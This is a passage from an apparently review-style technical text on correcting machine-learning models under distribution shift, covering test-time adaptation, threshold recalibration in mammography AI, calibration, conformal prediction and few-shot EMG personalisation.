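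New statistics are less accurate when they are estimated from fewer windows. The mean of n independent values has a standard error of σ/√n, which is half a standard deviation for four windows and an eighth for 64. Tang found that accuracy with 64 random windows from one person was within 0.018 of accuracy with the whole recording, and with 16 windows it was within 0.074. These tests used REFIT, so the figures reflect its axis correction as well as the new statistics.

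A long run of one activity, which can mislead REFIT's search for the axes, also distorts the normalisation statistics. Suppose a feature is about 2 when people sit and about 10 when they walk. In an equal mixture of the two, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 4, so normalisation maps sitting to −1 and walking to +1. During an hour at a desk, the feature varies only between about 1.5 and 2.5. If the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a slightly restless moment at 2.5 also maps to +1, and the network classifies it as walking.

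Short runs of consecutive windows are the riskiest to adapt on. On recordings from leg-worn sensors, REFIT's accuracy with only 16 windows of about a second each was 0.931 when the windows were chosen at random and 0.589 when they were consecutive. Tang suggests collecting windows in the background and sampling them across the day's activities.

### Errors that feed on themselves, and forgetting

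When a method keeps training on its own predictions, its mistakes become labels for later training. The larger the shift, the more of these labels are wrong from the start. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation*, cite results on Office-Home in which one source model reached over 90% accuracy on one target style after adaptation and about 60% on another. So these methods tend to be least reliable where the source-only model performs worst.

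According to *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022), a model that updates on a run of hard unlabelled examples may not recover even when the inputs become easy again.

A model can also adapt well and lose its old skill. Upadhyay (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Test-Time Training (UT3) for Efficient On-the-fly Domain Adaptive Dense Regression*, measured this on a network that estimates distances from a single camera image. Its average error, as a share of the true distance, was 0.115 on the real driving footage it came from and 0.322 on simulated night scenes. Fine-tuning on the night scenes lowered the night error to 0.263 but raised the error on the original footage to 0.462. A car that adapted this way overnight would start the morning with a much worse model than it had the day before. (The change from real to simulated images probably accounts for part of the original gap, so 0.322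 is not the cost of darkness alone.)

### Filters and resets

The most common safeguard is to train only on low-entropy inputs. Xiao and Snoek report that EATA, a successor to Tent, introduced this filter after its developers found that adapting on high-entropy inputs can make the model worse. But in the two-window example, dropping the uncertain standing window removes the only input that counteracts collapse. EATA therefore also skips inputs that are too similar to earlier ones. *RDumb++* (2026) describes both filters as slowing collapse without preventing it when conditions change quickly. Neither filter removes inputs on which the model is confidently wrong, as can happen when a watch is worn on the wrong wrist.

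Other methods make each update less harmful. SAR, described in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), looks for parameters around which the entropy is flat, so that a small wrong step changes little. In *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation*, Döbler, Marsden and Yang (2022) use a symmetric cross-entropy loss to train the student from the teacher, and pull the target features closer to the source domain.

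CoTTA, the method in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, resets a small random share of the student's weights to their source values at every step:

$$W\leftarrow M\odot W_0+(1-M)\odot W ,$$

where $W_0$ holds the source weights and M is a random pattern of ones and zeros. If each weight has a 1% chance of being reset at each step, about half of them will have gone back to the source value at least once within 69 steps. This limits how far the model can drift, and it also keeps undoing useful adaptation.

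RDumb resets the model all at once to a stored copy at fixed intervals, typically every 1,000 steps. According to *RDumb++*, a fixed schedule may discard useful adaptation or reset the model only after it has collapsed. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), adding RDumb's resets to ROID, a strong adaptation method, prevented collapse but lowered accuracy on the easier streams of CCC, a benchmark of long image streams with changing corruptions. Two recent methods without such resets, CMF and REM, did well on the easy and medium streams but collapsed on the hard one.

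### Adapting only when something has changed

A better schedule would depend on the data. Upadhyay's method adapts a distance-estimation model only on frames that look unfamiliar. An extra part of the network fills in hidden patches of each image and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. If the uncertainty is higher than on nearly all the source images, the network trains on that frame for a few steps, starting from the source weights, and keeps the updated weights until the next unfamiliar frame.

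Training on every frame lowered the night error from 0.322 to 0.251, the fog error from 0.301 to 0.233 and the rain error from 0.281 to 0.228. Choosing frames by uncertainty reached the best accuracy about 70% faster. With one of the training objectives, however, the night error fell until about 16 steps per frame and then rose. Frequent adaptation also eventually made the estimates worse when each round started from the previously adapted weights instead of the source weights.

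Antonazzi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *When to Adapt*, studied a robot whose network labels every pixel of its camera image with a type of object. The robot carries a library of adapters, small add-on sets of weights each trained for one environment. To adapt, it merges the adapters whose training images most resemble what it sees. The robot does no training itself, so the method can't collapse as Tent can. However, each change of adapters takes about 0.55 seconds on the robot's computer at full power, longer than the rest of the processing.

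The group's detector combines three signals:

- **Appearance.** The current image moves away from a running average of recent images.
- **Fit.** The nearest loaded adapter is now more than twice as far from the current images as it was just after loading.
- **Content.** The types of object in the predictions differ from those in similar past situations.

If the appearance changes, one of the other two signals has to confirm it before the robot switches adapters. If it doesn't, both have to agree. The tests used 50 sequences of 16 environments each, and the score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over object types:

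| When the adapters change | Changes per environment | Overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 38.6 |
| When the prediction entropy changes | 0.3 | 38.4 |
| When the average features change | 0.5 | 41.8 |
| Every 120 frames | 4.3 | 43.9 |
| Three signals | 3.9 | 44.8 |
| Every frame | 518 | 46.2 |

The entropy trigger fired a few times at the start and then stopped. Antonazzi and colleagues explain that a single peak in entropy can block later triggers, because a model that isn't being trained never becomes more confident. The three signals beat a timer by only 0.9 points, though the group had set the timer to match their detector's average frequency, which nobody would know in advance.

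They also tested a new sensor by applying adapters trained on iPhone images of indoor scenes to images from a digital SLR camera. Over sequences that mixed these images with outdoor scenes, the overlap was 36.6% without adapters, 41.0% when the three signals triggered adapter changes and 41.4% when the adapter changed at every frame. On a third camera, mounted on a robot, the fit signal never triggered a change until the group lowered its threshold from 2.0 to 1.5, because images from that camera lay further from every adapter. The detector can therefore need adjusting for a new sensor. The approach also still requires labelling beforehand, since the group trained the library's 1,626 adapters on labelled images.

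### When all the new data come from one class

A newly repaired machine produces only healthy data, which is the worst case for the methods above. Goodarzi and Schütze (2025), in *Practical Test-Time Domain Adaptation for Industrial Condition Monitoring by Leveraging Normal-Class Data*, note that AdaBN, Tent and SHOT all need several classes in the target data. With healthy data alone, lowering the entropy pushes a model to label everything healthy, and SHOT's variety term would force it to predict faults that aren't there.

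One method leaves the trained networks unchanged and builds a new fault detector on top of them. It takes the features that an ensemble of networks computes from healthy data, rescales them to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and keeps the two main directions of variation for each network. A later reading counts as abnormal if it lies far from its five nearest healthy neighbours. The system builds a new detector each time it detects a change of conditions, always from the original networks, so errors can't accumulate and the networks keep everything they learned in training.

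The tests covered seven fault-detection tasks with changes such as a different bearing, motor load or pair of sensors. Before adaptation, the ensemble's average accuracy was 99.8% under the original conditions and 54.0% under new ones. Afterwards, the detector separated healthy from faulty readings with an average AUC of 0.991 under new conditions, and a threshold that caught 95% of the faults gave false alarms on 3.2% of healthy readings. The accuracy and AUC figures aren't directly comparable, because some of the original models classified the type of fault, while the new detector only detects whether there is one. In the worst case, which used a different group of bearings, the false-alarm rate was 18.8%.

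Goodarzi and Schütze didn't run the three rival methods on these tasks, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Their approach also requires someone to know that the machine is healthy when the new data come in. A fault already present would become part of the reference, and later readings with the same fault would look normal. The false-alarm rates depend on a threshold chosen using examples of faults from the new conditions, which a factory doesn't have on the day after a repair.

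## Resetting scores and decision thresholds

The corrections described so far change the signal, the training or the network. Sometimes none of these needs changing, because the model still ranks patients correctly and only its scores have moved. Suppose that on the old scanner, a model gives two patients with cancer scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and three without cancer 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two groups. On a new scanner, the same patients get 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. The order is the same, but the old threshold now misses one cancer. A threshold of 0.35 would separate the two groups again.

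Ranking, which the AUC measures, depends only on the order of the scores. Score calibration concerns their values: among patients who get 0.8, about 80% should have the disease. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\,\big| ,$$

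where $n_b$ of the n predictions fall in bin b. The operating point is a separate choice, and it can be right even if the calibration is poor. A model whose scores are all exactly half the true probabilities makes the same decisions as a calibrated one if its threshold is halved too.

### One threshold on several machines

Breast screening programmes often use machines from several makers with a single AI system. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial system on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss programme. It gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 100. The group chose thresholds that maximise Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, first for all machines together (23) and then for each machine:

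| Machine | Women flagged at 23 | Cancers flagged at 23 | Own threshold | Women flagged | Cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 60 of 62 | 37 | 12.9% | 58 of 62 |
| GE | 22.7% | 18 of 20 | 30 | 17.2% | 18 of 20 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 21 of 33 | 16 | 8.4% | 25 of 33 |

The cancers in the table are those that radiologists found at screening. Separate thresholds cut the share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% overall and caught two more of these cancers. On the Philips machine, the system still missed eight of 33 cancers. Moving a threshold can't improve the system's ranking, and Blum and colleagues suspect that the vendor trained the system on too few Philips images. They chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new ones.

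Updates to a single machine can have the same effect. In a UK programme, the share of women an AI system recalled for further tests roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography equipment, as de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) report in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*. They had to set a separate threshold for each software version.

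In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested three AI systems on Swedish mammograms with thresholds set on the wrong data. With a threshold set on Philips images, the systems detected 13 to 33% fewer cancers on GE images than with the right threshold. With a threshold set on GE images, false positives on Philips images rose by 63 to 442%. Philips images therefore needed a higher threshold than GE images, whereas in the Swiss result they needed the lowest, so a clinic can't reuse a correction worked out for a different AI system.

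The right threshold depends on the people as well as the machine. When Schurz and colleagues set the threshold on women aged 40 to 49 and applied it to all ages, false positives rose by 130 to 232%. All three systems were less accurate in the younger women than in those over 70, so they probably needed a lower threshold for that younger group to reach the required detection rate.

### Matching scores by rank

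All these thresholds depended on knowing who had cancer. Unsupervised Prediction Alignment (UPA) does without that information. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*. It needs a set of scores from the old scanner, called the reference set, and a set of unlabelled scores from the new one. Let $F_{\text{ref}}(s)$ and $F_{\text{new}}(s)$ be the shares of scores in each set that are no higher than s. UPA replaces every new score with the reference score of the same rank:

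$$T(s)=F_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{new}}(s)\big).$$

UPA replaces each score from the new scanner with the reference score at the same percentile. If 0.30 is higher than 94% of the scores on the new scanner, and 0.55 is higher than 94% of the reference scores, then 0.30 becomes 0.55. Between matched percentiles, UPA interpolates linearly. The clinic keeps its old threshold, which now flags about the same share of patients as it did on the old scanner. The AUC stays the same because the order of the patients doesn't change.

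Roschewitz and colleagues trained a network on 12,285 breast screening cases and set its threshold on a Hologic scanner, at the point where sensitivity and specificity were equal. They then tested it on three scanners that it had never met, using 1,000 unlabelled cases from each for the alignment:

| New scanner | Country | Youden's index before | Youden's index after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
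| Siemens | UK | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE | UK | 0.644 | 0.640 |

Alignment more than doubled the Youden index on the Giotto scanner but hardly changed it on the Siemens and GE scanners. The index can stay the same when sensitivity and specificity change. For example, a sensitivity of 0.9 with a specificity of 0.7 gives 0.6, and so do two rates of 0.8. Before alignment, sensitivity and specificity had drifted apart on all three scanners, and afterwards they were close to equal again. On the Siemens and GE scanners, alignment therefore reduced one kind of error and increased the other. A clinic might value this, since it approved the system for a particular balance between missed cancers and false alarms.

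Only the Giotto images came from Hungary, so they differed from the rest in both the scanner and the women imaged. UPA corrects the combined shift in scores whatever its cause, which is convenient here but risky in general.

Aligning the scores also restores their original meaning, which moving the threshold doesn't. In one example, the expected calibration error was 0.13 on the reference scanner, 0.29 on a new scanner and 0.14 after alignment. The model was not well calibrated on the reference scanner, and alignment reproduces those errors. But a radiologist who reads images from several machines can then interpret a given score the same way on each. Blum and colleagues worry that a low score on their Philips machine could persuade a radiologist to dismiss a suspicious finding.

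On the Giotto, 250 unlabelled cases (1,000 images) were enough to restore the balance, and about 1,000 reference cases gave stable results. A busy screening site collects 250 cases in days.

The group also simulated a software update by sharpening the images from one scanner partway through a stream of 250 cases a week. Each week they refitted the alignment on the previous two weeks. The update upset the balance between sensitivity and specificity at once, and alignment soon restored it. In the first week after an update, however, the alignment is still based on scores from before the update. Each scanner has its own alignment, so an update to one doesn't affect the others.

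### When more patients are ill

UPA assumes that the AUC does not drop on the new scanner and that the share of ill patients is about the same as in the reference set. If that share rises, rank matching can hide the increase.

Suppose that 10% of the reference patients are ill, and that the model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. It flags 9% of all patients correctly and another 9% wrongly, 18% in total. The hospital then takes over a clinic where 20% of patients are ill, but the scanner is the same and the scores of ill and of healthy people are distributed as before. The old threshold would still work, and would flag 18% of patients correctly and 8% wrongly, 26% in total. UPA instead stretches the scores until only 18% of patients pass the threshold. Since 20% are ill, even a perfect ranking would then miss a tenth of the ill patients.

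With an imperfect ranking the loss is larger. If the scores of ill and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, the results per 1,000 patients are:

| | Ill patients | Flagged | Ill patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference hospital | 100 | 180 | 10 | 90 |
| New clinic, old threshold | 200 | 260 | 20 | 80 |
| New clinic, after UPA | 200 | 180 | 47 | 27 |

Sensitivity falls from 90% to 77%, but a manager who watches only the share of patients flagged would miss the drop, because that share is 18% at both places.

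If only 10% of patients were ill but the scanner raised every score by about 0.4 of a bell curve's standard deviation, the model would also flag 26%, and UPA would be exactly right. The share flagged can't distinguish the two cases. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes using UPA to raise an alarm when the aligned scores differ much from the originals. The alarm would go off in both cases, so someone would still have to find the cause.

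How much this matters depends on how common the disease is. If the share of ill people in a screening programme doubled from 0.8% to 1.6%, the same model would flag 11.3% of people instead of 10.6%, and UPA would lower its sensitivity only from 90% to 89.4%. Assuming that the share stays the same is therefore fairly safe in screening, but much less so in a hospital department where a third of the patients may be ill. If the new share is known, Roschewitz and colleagues suggest resampling the reference set to match it, which in the earlier example would mean 20% ill patients and an unchanged threshold. They advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear.

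Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) tested the assumption in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*. Their networks tell dividing cells from lookalikes in breast tumours. They set the threshold on two scanners and used the model on a third, where 35 to 43% of the candidate cells were dividing. They then removed cells at random until the share was 20% or 60%. The table gives F1 scores for a small network, which are comparable only within a column because F1 depends on the share of positives:

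| Correction | Natural share | 20% dividing | 60% dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (old threshold) | 0.725 | 0.609 | 0.784 |
| UPA | 0.760 | 0.566 | 0.771 |
| Class shares from the confusion matrix | 0.545 | 0.410 | 0.720 |
| One offset, fitted to a larger model | 0.762 | 0.646 | 0.832 |
| Threshold chosen with target labels | 0.762 | 0.666 | 0.842 |

UPA helped at the natural share but did worse than no correction at both altered shares, which is negative transfer. Estimating the class shares, the usual remedy for label shift, did even worse. On one scanner, 35% of cells were dividing, but the network labelled only 21% as dividing and the estimated share was 8%. The lymph node model described earlier failed in the same way.

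The offset works differently. Gao and colleagues had trained the small network to imitate a large pathology model, which was more robust to new scanners but far slower. They ran the large model once on a few unlabelled images from the new scanner and looked for the number b that brings the small network's predictions closest to it:

$$\hat b=\arg\min_b\;-\frac1n\sum_x\Big[q(x)\log\sigma(z(x)+b)+(1-q(x))\log\big(1-\sigma(z(x)+b)\big)\Big].$$

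Here z is the small network's score, σ converts it to a probability, and q is the large model's probability. At the minimum, the two models' average probabilities on these cells are equal. The small network therefore takes its estimate of how common dividing cells are from the large model, without assuming anything about the old scanner. Five images, or about 150 cells, were enough.

The correction can only be as good as the large model's own operating point. When the large model labelled too many cells as dividing, the correction raised F1 by only 0.004. All the results come from one type of tumour and three scanners. Removing cells at random also changes their proportions but not their appearance.

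### A threshold reset in London clinics

Google's breast screening system has had its decision thresholds reset in working clinics. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran it at 12 London sites, grouped into two screening services, for about two months from late 2023. It read 9,266 cases, and its results did not affect anyone's care. The researchers had set the threshold for each service on older images, mostly from 2016.

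After two weeks the system was recalling far more women than the human first reader, the radiologist or radiographer who looks at each mammogram first. Nobody had the final diagnoses yet, so the group used the recall rate instead, aiming for one no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. They also limited the predicted number of cases going to a panel for a decision.

| | AI recall rate | First reader's recall rate |
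|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

Over the first period, the original thresholds flagged about 260 more of the 3,678 women than the first readers did. The ranking was no worse, with a per-breast AUC of 0.98 both in these clinics and in the earlier images. Resetting the thresholds brought service 1 to its target but left service 2 more than five points above the first reader.

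Kelly and colleagues name several possible reasons for the drift. Clinics had bought newer machines in the eight years since the original images, and the human readers had become more selective, especially at service 2. Cancer was also more common in the weeks after the reset than before it. Setting thresholds to match the human recall rate has the same weakness as UPA, since a real rise in cancer looks like a threshold that is too low. The target also shifts when the human readers drift. The new thresholds must have missed some cancers that the old ones would have flagged, but the clinics found only 73 cancers in the whole study, too few to measure the loss precisely.

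In a larger set of past screenings, the system recalled 10.9% of the 4,692 women imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions, against 6.3% of the 77,840 imaged on the older Lorad Selenia. Both machines are made by Hologic, so one threshold for each manufacturer would not be enough. The comparison doesn't adjust for differences between the two groups of women, although the study found broadly consistent performance across age, ethnicity and breast density.

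### Temperature scaling

Some uses need the probability itself, for instance to tell a patient their risk. Temperature scaling, the simplest way to correct overconfident probabilities, divides a network's scores z by one number T before the softmax function:

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(z/T).$$

Developers choose the temperature T that maximizes the probability the model gives to the correct answers in a labelled validation set. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence in every prediction, and a T below 1 raises it. Neither changes which class is most likely, so accuracy stays the same.

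If a scanner makes every feature 1.5 times larger, as in the earlier example, dividing the scores by T = 1.5 would undo the error exactly. But a developer who fits T on the old scanner can't know that. If the new scanner instead lowers every score by 2, no T can help. An ill patient's score falls from 2 to 0, a probability of 0.5, and dividing 0 by T still gives 0. Adding an offset like Gao and colleagues' would correct this.

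*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compared temperature scaling with more elaborate methods on eight tasks with real shifts, including new mammography scanners and new tissue stains. None of the methods used data from the new setting. For single networks, the most helpful step was adding unrelated photographs of textures to the validation set, equal to about a tenth of its size. Methods designed for shifted data were not significantly better than temperature scaling with these textures. The network can't give a right answer for a texture, so fitting on such images probably raises the temperature T and makes the model more cautious. This helps in a new setting, where the model is usually overconfident.

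The extra caution made calibration worse on several tasks when the data resembled the training data. Networks that started from large pretrained models were better calibrated under shift, whichever correction was used. When several networks were averaged, it worked best to calibrate each one before averaging, without the textures.

### Prediction sets under shift

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a probability, and sizes the sets so that they contain the true answer at a chosen rate, say 90%. The usual recipe needs labelled examples that the model didn't train on:

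1. For each example, compute a score that is high when the model finds the true answer unlikely, such as 1 minus its probability.
2. With n examples, take the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, in ascending order. With 99 examples this is the 90th.
3. For a new input, include every answer whose score is no higher than that value. If it is 0.7, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.3.

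The 90% rate, called the coverage, is guaranteed however bad the model is, as long as the new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. A new mix of people can break this guarantee. Suppose the sets cover 95% of easy cases and 75% of hard ones, and three quarters of the labelled cases are easy, for an average of 90%. At a hospital where three quarters of the cases are hard, the coverage is 80%. Weighting the labelled cases to match the new mix would correct this, but the new mix is normally unknown. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) addresses this problem.

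Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, measured the loss for a system that recognises human actions. They set thresholds for 90% coverage on the old data, either one for all actions or one for each:

| New condition | Coverage, one threshold | Worst action, one threshold | Worst action, separate thresholds | Answers per set, one threshold |
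|---|---|---|---|---|
| New people | 88.1% | 69.9% | 77.2% | 3.85 |
| New camera views | 92.4% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 4.17 |
| A different dataset and sensor | 50.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.72 |

New people and new views hardly changed average coverage, but coverage for some actions fell well below 90%. With the new sensor, the prediction sets missed the correct answer half the time. They contained 0.72 answers on average, so at least 28% of them were empty.

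The group also proved that unlabelled data can't, in general, correct the thresholds for each class. Suppose a watch records many slow, rhythmic windows in a new population, and its model gives each a 5% probability of walking. If this is how the wearers normally walk, the threshold for walking must be low enough to include answers with a probability of 5%, but it needn't be if they are doing housework. The unlabelled windows are identical in both cases, so a method that covers both must add "walking" to the prediction sets for all these windows, which makes the sets unnecessarily large if the wearers were doing housework.

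Labels settle the question, and the number required can be calculated. For K classes, coverage 1 − α and confidence 1 − δ that every class is covered, each class needs at least

$$m=\left\lceil\frac{\log(\delta/2K)}{\log(1-\alpha)}\right\rceil$$

labelled examples before the method can give it a finite threshold. With 60 actions, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, m is 74, or 4,440 labels in total. For a test with two answers it is 42. In a screening programme that finds eight cancers per 1,000 women, collecting 42 cancers takes about 5,000 women and the time to confirm their diagnoses. These are minimum numbers, and the sets they give are large. With 79 labels per action, the sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary thresholds fitted to the same labels without the guarantee, and with 149 labels they were still 2.25 times as large.

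Methods without labels can still work when the shift is more limited. *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (2024) reports nearly full recovery of the target coverage on photographs with mild artificial corruptions, and on many with severe ones. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) bounds the lost coverage by the distance between the old and new distributions, and uses unlabelled data to reduce the loss. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) replaces the missing labels with the model's own predictions, which recovers some of the coverage on standard image collections but makes the prediction sets larger. Its guarantee holds only if the inputs of each class have changed by a limited amount. A watch worn on the wrong wrist can break that condition,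 and the model's predictions are then poor substitutes for labels.

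## Adapting to one person with a few labelled examples

Labels are easiest to get when the target domain is a single person, because the developer can ask that person to perform known actions. Much of the careful research on how much these labels help uses surface electromyography (EMG), which measures the voltages of contracting muscles through electrodes on the skin. EMG can control a prosthetic hand, or a computer through a wristband that detects finger movements.

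### Why a general model fails on one person

An electrode picks up a mixture of signals from the muscles beneath it, and the mixture depends on both the wearer's body and the fit of the device. *EMG-UP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists muscle shape, fat under the skin and how people perform a gesture as sources of variation. *LiteEMG-FM* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds electrode placement, the electrical properties of the skin and fatigue. A new wearer therefore causes both population shift and acquisition shift.

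Kaifosh and Reardon (2025), in *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction*, used a wristband developed at Meta to measure how much signals vary between people and between fittings of the band. Signals from the same gesture often differed as much across people and fittings as signals from two different gestures. They also trained a separate model for each of 100 people. For 98% of them, nobody else's model worked as well as their own. There were no obvious clusters of similar people, so a few models for different types of wrist couldn't cover the population.

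If one person's pinch looks like another person's thumb tap, that is a concept shift, and a few labelled examples can reveal it even when unlabelled data can't.

Training on the new person alone usually fails for lack of data. A user who performs 52 gestures once each supplies 52 short recordings, and even a small network has millions of parameters. Kaifosh and Reardon's single-person models were still improving when the training data increased from two recording sessions to four, but most users would not tolerate four sessions before a device works. Personalisation therefore starts from a model trained on other people.

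### Ways to use a calibration session

The cheapest method leaves the network unchanged. It computes the representation h(x) of every labelled window and averages these for each gesture k:

$$c_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}h(x_i),\qquad \hat y=\arg\max_k\frac{c_k\cdot h(x)}{\lVert c_k\rVert\,\lVert h(x)\rVert}.$$

The device labels each new window of sensor data with the gesture whose average points in the most similar direction. Suppose the representation has two features and the user's averages are (4, 1) for a fist and (1, 3) for a pinch. A new window at (2, 3) has a cosine similarity of 0.74 to the fist and 0.96 to the pinch, so the device reports a pinch. The method can't recognise a gesture that the user skipped during calibration, because that gesture has no average.

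A second option is to freeze the network and refit its last layer on the user's examples. Kirichenko and colleagues refit the last layer to make models rely less on misleading features. A third option is to fine-tune the whole network, which can also change the representation. Developers sometimes use a smaller step size for the earlier layers so that the network keeps more of what it learned from other people.

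Odeyemi and Zhang (2026), in *Personalising a Cross-User Surface Electromyography Encoder Under a Small Calibration Budget*, compared all of these on three public collections with 77 people in total. For each person, they trained a network on everyone else in the same collection and then adapted it with the same few repetitions of each gesture. The collections have 27, 40 and 10 people, who made 52, 49 and 41 gestures respectively. The score is macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over gestures so that each counts equally:

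| Method | 27 people, 1 repetition | 27 people, 3 repetitions | 40 people, 1 repetition | 40 people, 3 repetitions | 10 people, 1 repetition | 10 people, 3 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Nearest average | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Last layer only | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Whole network, small steps in the earlier layers | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
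| Whole network | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Clinic's classifier, trained on the user alone | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

Without adaptation the network was nearly useless. Fine-tuning all of it worked best at every number of repetitions tested, scoring 0.91 with five repetitions in the 27-person collection, and 0.98 and 0.64 with four repetitions in the other two. When users gave the most repetitions, scores varied less between users with full fine-tuning than with the nearest average in the two larger collections, but slightly more in the ten-person collection. In the 27-person collection, scores with five repetitions ranged from 0.82 to 0.97 with full fine-tuning and from 0.56 to 0.88 with the nearest average.

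The nearest-average method recovered between 52% and 78% of the gain from full fine-tuning at the smallest and largest budgets. It needs one pass through the network and stores one average per gesture, which comes to 13,568 numbers for 53 classes (52 gestures and rest) and 256 features. Fine-tuning needs a device or server that can run training, plus a copy of all 3.3 million parameters for each user. At four bytes per parameter, each copy takes up about 13 megabytes, which is a lot for a small chip in a prosthesis but trivial for a phone. Odeyemi and Zhang counted parameters and training steps but didn't measure time or battery use.

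### Why refitting the last layer did badly

Refitting only the last layer did worst of the four adaptations in every case except the 40-person collection with four repetitions, where it scored higher than the nearest average (0.77 against 0.73). Odeyemi and Zhang conclude that a linear layer can't separate a new user's gestures in the old representation, and that classifying by distance to an average works better because its boundaries aren't flat.

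The formula for the nearest average doesn't support this explanation. The length of h(x) is the same whichever gesture it is compared with, so the winning gesture is the one with the largest value of

$$\frac{c_k}{\lVert c_k\rVert}\cdot h(x),$$

which is a linear function of h(x). A last layer with the weights $c_k/\lVert c_k\rVert$ would make exactly the same predictions as the nearest average. So a better last layer existed, and training failed to find it.

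The refit last layer probably trailed the averages because of its training schedule. The refit ran for 30 passes with a step size of 0.0003, and one repetition per gesture gives few steps per pass. This would also explain why the last layer caught up as the repetitions increased. One could try starting the last layer at the averages and training from there. Full fine-tuning did better than any of these frozen-network methods, so the representation probably does need to change, but the experiment gives little evidence of how good a properly fitted last layer would be.

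### The classifier a clinic would fit

A clinic fitting a prosthesis today typically trains a small classifier on the patient's data alone. It computes a few hand-made features, such as the size of the signal and how often it crosses zero, and applies linear discriminant analysis, which has an exact solution and so needs no iterative training. The fine-tuned network outperformed this classifier by 0.11 to 0.24 in the 27- and 40-person collections. In the ten-person collection, the clinic's classifier outperformed the network by 0.25 with one repetition and 0.21 with three.

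Odeyemi and Zhang offer two explanations. One is that the network has less room to improve where the clinic's classifier is already strong, but the network still beat it in the 40-person collection, where that classifier was strongest. The other, that nine people are too few to train on, fits the results better, although in their earlier work the network kept most of its advantage with as few as nine training people. The ten-person collection also differs in its electrodes and sampling rate, so the cause remains uncertain. A developer with data from only a handful of people should at least test the clinic's method first. That method also beat the nearest average in two of the three collections, so it is often the better choice on a device that can't run training.

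All 77 people had intact limbs, and calibration and testing came from the same recording session. The scores therefore apply to users whose electrodes haven't moved since calibration, which is the easiest case.

### How many other people, and how many minutes

Le, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Subject Pretraining Enables Short-Calibration Personalization for Closed-Corpus Surface EMG Speech Decoding*, varied the number of other people in the pretraining data and the length of the new person's calibration session. Their system turns muscle activity in the face and neck into text, for people who can't speak aloud. Each of 27 healthy volunteers spoke and mimed the same 50 sentences, giving about 21 minutes of data per person. The paper reports the character error rate, which is the number of letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the output, divided by the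 length of the true text.

The network started from one that other researchers had trained on 18.7 hours from a single person. Le and colleagues trained it further on 26 of their volunteers, then fine-tuned it on the 27th:

| Training | Character error rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the new user only, about 14 minutes | 68.0% |
| Trained on 26 others, no calibration | 49.3% |
| Trained on 26 others, then fine-tuned on the new user | 21.7% |
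| The same, but starting from random parameters | 44.9% |

Neither the other people's data nor the calibration data was enough alone. With the same calibration data, training on one other volunteer instead of 26 gave an error rate of 74.4%. Error fell most steeply between five and 15 people and was still falling at 26. The average from random parameters was poor partly because training failed completely in five of the 27 runs.

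The length of the session mattered less. The error rate was 25.4% with one minute of calibration, 20.5% with three minutes, 18.6% with ten and 21.7% with the full 13. The increase at 13 minutes may come from the extra training steps rather than the extra data, because every run made the same number of passes through its data and longer sessions therefore meant more steps. Three minutes looks sufficient under this schedule, but a schedule tuned for longer sessions might make better use of them.

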